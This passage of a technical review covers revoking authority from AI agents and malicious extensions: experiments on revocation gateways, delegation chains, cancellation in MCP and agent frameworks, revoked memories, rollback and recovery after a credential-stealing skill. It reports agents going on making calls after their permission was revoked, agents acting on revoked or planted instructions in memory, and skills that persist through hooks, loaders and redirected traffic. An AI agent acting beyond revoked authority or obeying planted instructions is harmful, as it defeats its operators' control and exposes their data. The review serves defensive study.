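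Each task ran twice under each of three conditions, for 60 runs in all. In one condition, the agent's permission stayed active for comparison. In the other two, the test revoked it immediately after the agent's first call finished, before the agent saw the result.

| | Normal revocation | Revocation with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31, all denied | 344, all allowed |
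| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The 145 changes came from 16 of the 20 runs with the fault. Two more runs made calls that changed nothing, and the other two stopped after the first call. After the researchers fixed the fault, they did two more runs, and the gateways denied all eight later calls.

The number of calls doesn't measure how much worse the fault is, because an agent that keeps getting refusals gives up sooner. The agent also completed only 4 of the 60 tasks correctly, and a more capable model might make fewer stray calls or do more damage with each one. The count of 145 excludes read-only calls, which may be all a credential-stealing extension needs.

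### What it costs to confirm a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang built a program that collects gateway receipts and evidence of effects, and reports whether a revocation is complete, partial, uncertain or violated. A late receipt can't erase a recorded violation. In eight test cases, only one revocation was complete. Counting a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave the wrong answer in the other seven, and waiting for all the gateway receipts still gave five wrong answers. The program classified all eight correctly, but the researchers had designed the cases themselves. Recording receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds on one machine.

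They also simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways. To pass, a method had to deliver every revocation, leave evidence that others could check, keep legitimate calls working and stay within limits on traffic. The table gives results for some of the methods when an operator withheld revocations from 20 per cent of the gateways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Push, with repair through other gateways and a public log | Passed, with 0.9 forbidden calls and 8.0 messages per gateway |
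| Reading a signed log every 10 seconds | Passed, with 50.5 forbidden calls and 6.0 messages per gateway |
| Push alone | Failed, because it delivered only 80 per cent of revocations |
| Permissions that expire after 60 seconds | Failed, because expiry leaves no evidence of a revocation |
| A check on every call, refusing if the check fails | Failed, with 600 messages per gateway and a 20 per cent loss of legitimate use |

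These results come from simplified models, not tests of real products, and the choice of requirements affects which method does best. Expiring permissions fail here for lack of evidence, even though they reliably end old authority within a minute. An employer that mainly wants to stop a malicious extension might reasonably prefer them.

Two results did not meet the researchers' expectations. When the operator withheld revocations from half the gateways, push with repair still allowed only 1.7 forbidden calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. They had also predicted that allocating protection according to risk would improve two measures of harm by at least 30 per cent over treating all calls alike. In 204 benchmark runs, both measures were slightly worse on average.

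Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that while receipts are missing, an organisation could pause the agent's new calls, check each one with a live lookup, or stop the affected parts of the agent's task. They don't recommend one option for every case. If an extension may be stealing credentials, pausing is the safest option because an agent paused by mistake can resume, but the organisation can't recall data that has already left.

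## Revoking delegated and queued work

Pausing an agent doesn't stop work it has already delegated or scheduled. Suppose the skill that draws charts can also keep them up to date. The agent starts a sub-agent (a second agent with its own task and a share of the first one's authority) to collect new figures, schedules a job for every morning, and asks the cloud service to prepare a large export. If the user then uninstalls the skill, the job still runs the next morning because the scheduler has its own copy of the instructions and credentials and doesn't check the skills folder.

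Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use authority in this way. Each kind outlasts the extension for a different reason:

| Carrier | Why it outlasts the extension | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | It runs separately, with permissions it received at the start | Ending it and whatever it started, and refusing its later requests |
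| Derived token | Services accept it without checking the token it came from | Refusal by the issuer and by every service with a saved answer |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler starts it afresh each time | Deleting the schedule and blocking runs already under way |
| Webhook, an address that a service calls when something happens | Each new event starts more work | Removing the address and rejecting calls already sent |
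| Queued message | The queue keeps it until a worker collects it | A check when the worker acts on it |
| Remote task | Another company runs it on its own machines | A block at that company, with proof of how the task ended |
| Reservation | The provider only needs a confirmation to complete it | A check at the moment of confirmation |

An administrator who wants to revoke all of these has to know who passed authority to whom, and which of those grants depended on the revoked one.

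### Grants that depend on other grants

Database researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s. In System R, an experimental IBM database, a table's owner could let another user read the table and pass that permission on. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, proposed that after a revocation, everyone should have the permissions they would have had if the revoked grant had never been made. The database recorded the time of each grant to work this out.

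Suppose A and D each have a permission directly from the owner, and three grants follow:

- At time 10, A grants the permission to B.
- At time 20, B grants it to C.
- At time 30, D also grants it to B.

A now revokes its grant. B keeps the permission because D also granted it. C loses it, because without A's grant B would have had nothing to pass on at time 20. If D had made its grant at time 15, B could have passed on D's permission at time 20, and C would keep it.

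The general procedure is recursive. When a user loses a grant, the database finds the earliest grant the user still has, received at time *t*. It deletes every grant the user made before *t*, then repeats the procedure for each person who lost a grant. If the user has no grants left, the database deletes every grant they made.

*On an Authorization Mechanism* (Fagin, 1978) identifies a flaw in the original system, which stored at most one grant of each type between the same two users. Suppose B grants C the permission again at time 40. When A revokes, C should keep the permission, because B had D's grant by time 40. But if the database stored only B's grant from time 20, it will wrongly remove C's permission. Storing only the later grant causes a different error. If C had passed the permission to E at time 35, that grant would seem to predate C's own permission, and a later revocation could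 delete it. Fagin's corrected version keeps every grant, so a system that logs agents' delegations should not merge repeated approvals into one entry.

Other rules give different results for the same example. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that ignores time and keeps a grant in force as long as its giver still has the permission from any source. The ledger in the paper's experiments instead ties each grant to the one earlier grant it relied on.

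| Rule | If D granted at time 30 | If D granted at time 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps (Griffiths and Wade) | C loses the permission | C keeps it |
| Giver's current permission | C keeps it | C keeps it |
| One recorded parent | C loses it | C keeps it only if B relied on D's grant |

The second rule is risky after an attack. B could be a malicious extension that started sub-agent C at time 20 to steal data. If an unsuspecting colleague then approved B at time 30, this rule would keep C in place. The other two rules remove C, but B still has D's approval under all three.

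Removing B as well takes a stronger kind of revocation. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations: A Classification*, distinguish eight kinds by combining three choices:

| Choice | Milder form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the direct recipient loses the permission | Global: grants that depended on the recipient go too |
| Dominance | Weak: the recipient keeps the same permission from other givers | Strong: the revocation also overrides givers whose own authority came from the revoker |
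| Resilience | Deletion: someone else can grant the permission again | Prohibition: a standing ban outweighs later grants |

Griffiths and Wade's rule is global and weak, and it works by deletion. A local revocation suits an employee who changes jobs, because colleagues can continue the work that employee delegated. A malicious extension calls for a global, strong revocation with a standing ban. Without the ban, a user who had missed the warning could approve the extension again. Even a strong revocation can't override another organisation's approval, because that organisation's authority never came from the revoker.

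Some agent identity services already claim to revoke whole delegation chains. In MacGuire's xChk, each delegation names a parent and can't exceed the parent's scope, and revoking an agent also revokes its descendants. MacGuire describes this design but doesn't prove it secure. The companies that integrate xChk supply the delegation chains in its tokens, so a token lists only the delegations they reported.

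### How much history a revocation needs

Choi and colleagues asked how much information a system must store to revoke authority correctly. In their opening example, an organisation authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2 to export some data. In a second version, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. Both versions have the same list of current permissions and the same full map of which agents can pass authority to which others through any number of steps. The organisation then revokes agent 1's authority while the export is waiting to run. The export should stop in the first version but go ahead in the second. A system that had stored only the list or the map wouldn't have enough information to decide whether to stop the export.

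Such ambiguities multiply quickly. Take *N* agents in a line, where the organisation authorises the first and each agent authorises the next. Anyone in the line, including the organisation, might also have authorised an agent further along. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 of these possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom today. But any of them can become decisive. If someone revokes every other grant to a particular agent, that agent can continue only if the shortcut exists. At least

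2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

histories therefore look identical now but require different decisions later. With ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

Telling them apart takes little storage, because 45 yes-or-no facts fit in 45 bits. Under the rules that Choi and colleagues study, one bit for each possible direct grant is enough, which is *N*² bits per permission, or 125 kB for 1,000 agents. Griffiths and Wade's rule needs more because it also uses the times of the grants. Allowing each agent to receive a permission from only one giver would reduce the total to the order of *N* log *N* bits, but the system could not record a second, independent approval. In the second version of the story, it would have to reject the organisation's direct grant to agent 2 or replace the one from agent 1.

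Discarding part of the history guarantees some mistakes. Suppose *m* possible grants are equally likely to exist or not, a system retains *b* bits of information about them, and someone then picks one at random to test. The system's average error rate is at least *p*, where *p* is at most one half and

*H*(*p*) = 1 − *b*/*m*

*H* is the function that gave the minimum size of Mozilla's revocation sets. A system that retains half the information gets at least 11 per cent of the answers wrong, no matter how well it reasons.

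Agents commonly work from summaries of long histories, so Choi and colleagues tested language models on the same problem using pairs of episodes. The episodes in each pair had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers, and a model solved a pair only if it got both right. Four open-weight models solved zero to two of 16 pairs when given an extract of the events of at most 256 tokens. They solved 15 or 16 when a trusted system also supplied its current decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from extracts. In that test, the two extracts in each pair were identical, so the model failed because information was missing, not because it reasoned poorly.

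Letting the model keep its own record was only partly successful. Versions of Qwen and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, updated a limited memory as events arrived. They then solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs, compared with 94 and 88 when given an exact ledger. The exact ledger always fitted within the memory limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap.

A separate experiment compared advice with enforcement. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 episodes. In one set, the system carried out the model's proposals and all eight actions took effect. In the other, a gate checked each proposal against a trusted ledger and none did. The episodes were synthetic and only a few models were tested, but the results support keeping the delegation record in the client or a gateway, where the model can't lose or change it.

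### Tokens that agents narrow offline

A central record misses any delegation that happens without it, and some tokens allow exactly that. Macaroons, a format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token add conditions to it and pass it on without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and computes a signature

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

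HMAC is a digest that depends on a key. To restrict the token to reading, the holder adds the condition *c*₁, "read only", and replaces the signature with

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

The recipient can add conditions in the same way but can't remove this one, because that would require *s*₀, which can't be derived from *s*₁. A service that knows *k* recomputes the chain and checks every condition. Biscuit, a newer format, does the same with public-key signatures, so services can verify tokens without holding the issuer's secret.

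An agent can give each sub-agent a copy of its token narrowed to a single folder, without a network request. But the issuer doesn't know how many copies exist or who has them. It can tell services to reject the original identifier, which every copy carries, though that also cuts off the harmless sub-agents.

Rejecting one branch is harder. Each block that a holder adds to a Biscuit token has its own revocation identifier, which all copies made from that point inherit. To reject the branch, the issuer has to learn this identifier from someone who has seen the token. If the malicious party holds the parent token, it can make a new branch. Services also have to receive the list of rejected identifiers, so they need at least some of the communication that the offline design avoided.

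Expiry works without that communication. An agent with an eight-hour token can add a ten-minute limit before passing it to a sub-agent, and nobody further along can extend that limit. A malicious extension won't limit its own token this way, so the client has to add the limit before the extension receives the token. Online checks restore more control, because a macaroon can require its holder to get a fresh proof from a named service, which can refuse once someone has revoked the extension. As with any lease, the work stops if the service is unavailable.

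Work started with a token can continue after the token expires. Zhu and Wang point out that the token may have been used to create another token, start a lasting job, or approve the first half of an operation whose second half never checks the token again. They accept expiry as evidence only if the service uses a trustworthy clock, allows for a stated error, and covers the work derived from the token.

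### Why cancellation doesn't prove that work has stopped

Long tool calls in MCP can run as tasks. The server returns a task identifier instead of a result, and the client uses that identifier to check progress or request cancellation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version of MCP and became an extension in the July 2026 version.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation request, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may stay marked as working after the acknowledgement, and may even finish normally. The client is allowed to delete all its records of the task as soon as it sends the request. That saves memory in ordinary use, but during a revocation the client should keep the task's identifier and continue checking its status until it is final.

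The earlier rule was more misleading because a task could be marked as cancelled while its work continued. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, servers should try to stop the work but must mark the task as cancelled. The newer rule at least lets the server keep reporting that the task is still working.

A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol through which agents give tasks to one another, offers a similarly limited guarantee. *Package a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for the protocol, tells users to expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, if the agent supports cancellation. The lack of updates doesn't show whether the task has stopped or is still running. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A client library, warns that the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. *Cancel Agent Task*, from the agent-building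 framework Agno, rules out cancellation for remote agents, which administrators control least.

Both protocols allow these outcomes because a remote system may no longer be able to stop the work. A sent email or a captured payment can't be cancelled, so a server can't guarantee that every cancellation will succeed.

Work can also continue after cancellation within a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no language model and logged when each action took effect. In all six, at least one kind of tool could act after the framework had reported to the caller that the run was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran in a separate thread. The same tool written in a style that Python can interrupt stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. Whether cancellation works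 can therefore depend on how a tool is written, which the person cancelling the run may not know.

Results for time limits varied more. In LangGraph, its JavaScript version and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool could still act after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action took effect anyway. LlamaIndex passed the test. OpenAI's Agents SDK stopped tools that it could interrupt and rejected time limits on those it couldn't, which at least avoids implying that they would stop at the deadline.

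Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A blocking job that sent no regular progress signals completed its action after cancellation. When the same job sent those signals, it detected the cancellation request and did not perform the action. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour. Administrators who rely on such a system should check that every long job sends the signals.

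Pausing an agent has a similar weakness. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, a parallel action in the same step went ahead while the run waited for a human decision. Rejecting the request afterwards couldn't undo the parallel action.

Khan tested the smallest programs that could show each fault, so the results establish that the faults exist but don't measure how often they occur. Khan also found 13 public incident reports that confirm some of the faults in real use, including failed cancellations. An action that occurs after cancellation is usually a single one that was already in progress, so it does less damage than a scheduled job that nobody has found. Khan's remedy, a gateway that refuses actions from a cancelled run, blocked every violation in the tests, but it only stops actions that pass through it.

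### Cutting off one source of authority

Once work has spread across several companies, one gate is no longer enough, and some of the work may have more than one legitimate source of authority. Zhu and Wang built their method around an example of this kind. In a concrete version, a marketing department and a finance department share an agent run by another company. Each department's approval is a root, a grant that starts a chain of delegation.

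With marketing's approval, the agent reserves advertising space and queues a message to confirm the booking later. Marketing then wants to stop, so its administrator cancels the task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the shared agent can still confirm the booking and commit marketing's money.

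Shutting down the shared agent would prevent that, but it would also end finance's work. Leaving it running because finance still approves could let marketing's booking go through on finance's authority. Zhu and Wang call this second error "laundering". A correct revocation has to close every path that depends on marketing's approval while leaving finance's work alone.

They call their goal root-scoped authorization quiescence. It means no provider covered by the revocation can accept a new action that relies on the revoked root, and every relevant action accepted earlier has been accounted for. The method has four main parts.

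The **cut** is a single recorded step in which a ledger retires marketing's approval and freezes a list of every system the authority could have reached and every message still in transit. From then on, nobody can create or extend authority from that approval. The cut doesn't block work that already has authority, so the shared agent could still confirm the booking at this point.

Each remaining piece of work has a record of which approvals would be sufficient and which one it used. If either department's approval was enough, the system can move the work from marketing's approval to finance's, but only through a new authorisation decision and only for the same remaining operation. If the work needed both approvals, it must stop. The change of approval doesn't automatically extend to sub-agents.

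Each provider installs a barrier at the point where it accepts actions, and the barrier refuses any action that relies on the retired approval. If the booking reached the advertising company before its barrier was in place, the booking stands. The company then issues a receipt that identifies the exact action and confirms that it can't lead to further ones. The company's own log shows whether the booking or the barrier came first, so nobody has to compare clocks between companies.

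**Messages in transit.** Two providers can each truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. For example, one checks its outgoing queue just before sending, and the other checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier. Its sender records sending it, and the receiving side records exactly one outcome: accepted into a known task, refused at a barrier, or expired. If *T* is the frozen list of messages, *S* the list that the senders recorded and *R* the list of those with a final outcome, the accounts balance only if

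*S* = *T* = *R*

with each identifier appearing once in each list. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

A separate program examines the evidence from all the providers and returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the administrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | All the evidence is present and no path from the revoked approval remains open | Rely on the revocation |
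| Not quiescent | The evidence shows live work, an unresolved message or an action accepted after a barrier | Stop that work or move it to another approval |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Obtain the evidence or isolate the system concerned |

One live job makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if another provider hasn't replied, because a known problem outweighs missing evidence. Waiting longer never turns either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict doesn't reverse a booking that the advertising company accepted before its barrier, and other work may still continue under finance's approval.

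Zhu and Wang prove that their method never wrongly returns "quiescent", provided nine assumptions hold. The most demanding are that no action can bypass a barrier and that the frozen list includes every system the authority could reach. A forgotten webhook at an unlisted provider would break the guarantee.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases against a working version of the ledger, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, which isolate the effect of the barrier, a worker process scheduled an action before anyone intervened, acknowledged a cancellation request, and then tried to carry out the action.

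| Intervention | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut, no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and barrier, then a restart of the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and barrier, with a second process that had opened the ledger earlier | 1 | Refused |

The remaining cases include missing barriers, unresolved messages and work that moves to another approval. Of the 11 cases that called for one of the three verdicts, six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate.

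A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang also gave it 44 altered records, including one in which they had moved the sending of a message to after the cut. They recomputed the affected digests so that the checker couldn't detect the changes from a mismatch. It still rejected all 44 because the events no longer made sense.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look because Zhu and Wang wrote the ledger, test cases, expected results and checker. The tests would not have revealed a mistaken assumption shared by all four. They also used no outside service. The actions were harmless entries in a local file, and labels such as "MCP" described the type of system being imitated. The results support the claim that a barrier stops a late action and that a cancellation or a cut alone does not. They don't show that any existing provider can install a barrier in time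 or supply the required receipts.

A provider can't be certified if it offers no way to list its pending work, block the revoked approval or confirm how a task ended. An outside observer can't tell whether such a provider has nothing left to do or has a delayed callback that will make a payment tomorrow. A program that returned "quiescent" would be wrong if the callback existed, but a program that never returned it would miss providers that had finished. Zhu and Wang's method returns "indeterminate", and no analysis of the same evidence could do better.

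The method is also difficult to apply to skills, because most of them share the agent's own approval. Retiring that root would also stop the user's legitimate work, and the ledger would have no other approval to move it to. A client could solve this by creating a separate root for each extension at installation and attaching that root to every sub-agent, job and message the extension causes. Work that a model started after reading several skills would need all of their roots.

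## What remains after an extension is removed

A malicious skill may have changed the agent's notes, its settings or code the agent wrote, and those changes remain after an administrator deletes the skill, revokes its tokens and stops the jobs it scheduled. Li and colleagues therefore consider removing a malicious skill insufficient.

| What remains | How it can still cause effects | What removes it |
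|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an open conversation | The model keeps following them | Starting a new conversation |
| Saved memories | The agent retrieves them in later sessions | Deleting them and any notes based on them |
| Standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md | The client reads them at the start of every session | Restoring a version from before the infection |
| Client settings | They can approve tools in advance or redirect traffic | Comparing them with a trusted copy |
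| Hooks | The client runs them on set events | Deleting the entries and reloading the client |
| New programs | They run without the agent | Rebuilding the machine |
| Generated code | It runs wherever the user's team deploys it | Reviewing and reverting the agent's changes |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker uses them from another computer | Revoking them at the service that issued them |

### Text, settings and programs

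A deleted skill's text stays in any conversation that has loaded it. Compaction, in which the client replaces a long conversation with a summary, doesn't reliably remove it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code restores skill bodies after compaction, shortening the large ones. It also rereads up to five recently modified files, so text that the skill wrote into a project file can return to the conversation too.

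If the skill's folder is also a plugin, the user has to reload plugins as well. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, the running session does not pick up changes to the plugin's hooks and MCP servers.

Settings can do more damage than text because the client applies them without involving the model. Li and colleagues describe two flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. A malicious repository could add hooks that ran before the user agreed to trust the folder, or change one address so that all the client's traffic, including login tokens, went to an attacker. Anthropic has fixed both, but a skill that can edit files may be able to change the settings of a folder the user already trusts.

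In the skills.sh campaign, deleting the skill did not remove the fake copy of Paperclip's server if an agent had already installed it. Zenity Labs found that the attacker had added a loader, a short piece of code that fetches other code, to this copy. The first time someone viewed or created a company record in the server, the loader downloaded the credential stealer and started it as a separate process, which would keep running even if the user closed Paperclip.

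Code the agent generated is the hardest remnant to recognise, because it looks like the agent's ordinary work. For example, a skill could tell the agent to add a package to every project, and colleagues who never installed the skill would then download that package. Someone has to review what the agent changed in each session that loaded the skill.

### When an agent remembers a revoked rule

Many agents have a memory, a database of facts from earlier sessions that the client searches for anything relevant to the current request. When a new fact contradicts an old one, some memory systems mark the old fact as invalid but keep it, so that people can later check what the agent knew at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether that mark stops an agent from acting on the old fact.

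The researchers studied Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. In each of nine scenarios, the memory received an old rule or instruction that allowed something harmful and a newer policy that forbade it. One old policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. They then asked an agent an ordinary question about the subject, gave it only the text of the best-matching records, without their marks, and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of nine models was tested ten times per scenario, for 810 trials per system.

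The researchers loaded the memories either by writing both records directly, marking the old one as revoked where the system allowed it, or by supplying contradictory text and leaving the system to detect the conflict.

| System | Records written directly | Contradictory text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy, ranked first | Marked it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default; returned it, ranked first, with the filter off | Never marked it |
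| langmem and cognee | Deleted it | Never marked it |
| Zep | Not possible | Marked it in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hid the mark from applications |

With directly written records, agents took the unsafe action in 44.2 per cent of trials on Graphiti and 42.1 per cent on mem0 with its filter off (699 of 1,620 trials combined). On the same data, they took no unsafe actions on mem0 with its filter on. The claim in the paper's abstract that "no system enforces revocation by default" is therefore too strong, since mem0 did enforce it when a mark was present, although it never created that mark itself.

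Explicit prohibitions helped but did not always prevent the unsafe action. In five scenarios the system prompt forbade the action, and agents still chose it in 116 of 900 trials, or 12.9 per cent. Most of these cases came from one scenario, in which the revoked policy required deleting all backups after a suspected breach. The prohibition in that scenario allowed an exception with written approval, and the revoked policy was worded to take precedence. Without this scenario the rate was 4.6 per cent. The rate was 81.0 per cent in the four scenarios with no prohibition, but those scenarios involved different actions, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the prohibition.

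More capable models did not do consistently better. Rates ranged from 15.0 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3 per cent. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts only lowered the overall rate from 43.1 to 37.2 per cent, because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated. Filtering out the marked records before the model saw them lowered it to zero.

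### The retrieval guard

Shen, Toyoda and Leung built a two-stage guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It first withholds any record the memory system has marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that concern the same subject but disagree, for example by giving different numbers, and withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the lower-ranked record as the older one. On a system that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current policy, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

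Where status marks were available, the guard reduced unsafe actions to 0 in 1,620 trials. This is no better than the simple filter, because both read the same mark. The results for contradictory text, where marks were mostly missing or hidden, are a better test of the second stage:

| System | Unsafe actions without the guard's second stage | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| mem0, filter on | 5 of 810, using the simple filter | 0 |
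| mem0, filter off | 24 of 810, using the simple filter | 0 |
| Zep | 364 of 810, with no defence | 315 |
| Graphiti | 81 of 810, with no defence | 83 |
| cognee | 44 of 810, with no defence | 53 |

The guard helped most on mem0 and slightly increased unsafe actions on two systems. It also withheld 22 of the 132 current records in this part of the study, so an agent using it would sometimes lack a rule that is in force.

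The study used an organisation's own outdated policies, not memories planted by an extension. In the scenario closest to an attack, agents followed a stored instruction to grant someone access in 115 of 180 trials. A planted memory may be harder to catch than an outdated policy, because uninstalling a skill does not mark the memories it created and there may be no newer record that contradicts them.

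Agents can also turn a revoked instruction into a new memory. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers took 356 unsafe decisions and saved each one as a record of what the agent had decided. The filter still removed the revoked policy, but later agents found the saved decision, and between 71.6 and 83.1 per cent of them chose the unsafe action. When the decisions instead went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, most were discarded, and the rates were 7.5 to 12.8 per cent. When a second agent with the same unfiltered memory reviewed 354 unsafe decisions, it agreed with 341 of them.

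A client could make this residue easier to remove by recording which extensions were loaded when the agent saved each memory. After a revocation, the user could then delete every memory from the affected sessions and any later memories based on them.

### Restoring an old version can restore its authority

Restoring a backup to undo an extension's changes may also restore the extension. A copy of a user's home directory can contain a skill's folder, the setting that enabled a plugin, an old approval, and tokens that are still valid.

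A backup covers only part of what the agent depends on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and found none with a general way to recheck every outside fact that a restored agent relies on. In one of the paper's attacks, an agent removed malicious code from a project, scanned the clean files and recorded a pass. The user then restored the files to their state before the clean-up, but the agent kept the passing result and released the malicious version as verified.

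Restoring an agent to an earlier state can revive a permission that has already been used. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, they restored the agent to the point just after it received the approval and told it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the approval service checked only the signature, but the service refused it when it kept its own record of used approvals. Two attempts with simulated services show only that the attack is possible, but Zheng and colleagues also cite a report of single-use tokens reappearing after a restore in HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets.

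The problem has had little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back.

An old version can also become unsafe without changing. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly rewrite small permission-checking programs to make them more efficient or clearer. One typical shortcut, which passed every test at the time, was to save the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the version number of the user's token changed.

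The researchers then changed the rules so that permission also depended on another grant or on how the system classified a resource. When someone revoked the other grant, the token's version number stayed the same, so the program went on using its saved answer. The system now had to choose which stored version to run, and Zhang and colleagues varied the tests it used to decide. They did the same for the choice of which version to edit next. Each row covers the same 72 histories:

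| Tests for the version to edit | Tests for the version to run | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

A safe program was always available, because the original checked permission on every request and still worked under the new rules. The system that relied on old test results selected a different program in 22 cases. This rate depends on which model wrote the programs, and 22 of the 24 written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe when the rules changed. The zero results also depend on good tests, since there were two failures on the separate tests.

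The same rule makes sense for extensions. The last working version is safe to restore only if it passes current checks, including one against the latest revocation list. The client should fetch that list before loading anything from the backup, and if no stored version passes, the extension should stay off. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, when a rule change invalidated every stored program, pausing prevented unsafe actions until a new program passed.

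### Recovering a machine that ran a credential stealer

Suppose a developer discovers that, two weeks ago, their agent followed the fake Paperclip setup guide and ran the stealer. The stealer collected keys, cloud credentials, and the settings of AI coding tools. Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and its machine as compromised in this case. The steps below combine security firms' advice with an order inferred from how the malware worked.

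1. Isolate the machine. Disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because shutting it down destroys evidence in its working memory. For a different malicious skill, Snyk advised blocking the attacker's address at the firewall immediately, before checking which skills were installed. This also protects colleagues who have the same skill.

2. Preserve evidence. The stealer's file was deleted soon after it started, so the remaining traces matter. They include the skill's folder, the agent's conversations and the company's network logs, which may show an upload to the attacker's server. The loader in the fake Paperclip server also wrote the time of its first run into a file called `.tsbuildinfo`. Cleaning the machine first could erase these traces.

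3. Revoke sessions from a clean machine. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, warns that malicious skills can act through sessions in which the agent is already signed in. Changing a password doesn't always end those sessions. The developer should start with accounts that can create or reset other credentials, such as email and cloud administration.

4. Rotate secrets, meaning replace them and disable the old ones, also from the clean machine, where the malware can't read the new ones. As after the Drift breach, this means everything the attacker could have read. The developer should also look for keys, users and email-forwarding rules that the attacker created, since these keep working after the stolen secret stops.

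5. Remove persistence outside the machine. The changes may have spread to code repositories, synchronised settings or a memory shared with other agents. A rebuilt machine would download them again.

6. Rebuild the machine. The developer should erase it, reinstall the system from a trusted source, and restore documents and reviewed code, but not old programs, settings or skills. Deleting the known malicious files is quicker, but it leaves anything the investigators missed. The new secrets go onto the machine only after the rebuild.

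If two people are available, one should start revoking sessions while the other copies the evidence. The attacker can use a stolen key at any time, and disabling it at the cloud service doesn't disturb the evidence on the developer's disk.

Having a person rotate the secrets is safer than leaving it to an agent that may crash and restart from a saved state. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new cloud key and fails before recording it. After a rollback, the agent requests another key, and the first stays active but untracked.

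### What recovery can undo

Some effects are fully reversible, while others leave a cost that someone has to make good.

| Effect | Reversible | Can only be compensated for | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed settings or code | Restore a checked earlier version | Repair damage if the code has already run elsewhere | |
| Deleted files | Restore them from a backup | Recreate them if there is no backup | Lost if nobody can recreate them |
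| Payment | Cancel it if the bank hasn't processed it | Ask for a refund | Lost if the recipient refuses |
| Email sent to a customer | | Send a correction | The customer has read it |
| Stolen access key | Disable it | Repair what the attacker did with it | Any data the attacker copied |
| Stolen customer records or source code | | Notify and help the people affected | The attacker's copy |

Rolling back an agent does not undo its effects on outside systems, and the agent may repeat them. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank, then restored it to the moment before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials. The bank's check for duplicates missed the second payment because it relied on the payment's reference number, and the agent generated a new one each time. Someone should therefore compare a restored agent's record of completed actions with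 the bank's before restarting it.

Disclosed data is the clearest permanent loss. Disabling a stolen key makes the attacker's copy useless, but no such step exists for a customer's medical history or a company's source code. Rotating an encryption key doesn't help either if the attacker has already copied both the key and the file it opens, because the old key still decrypts that copy.
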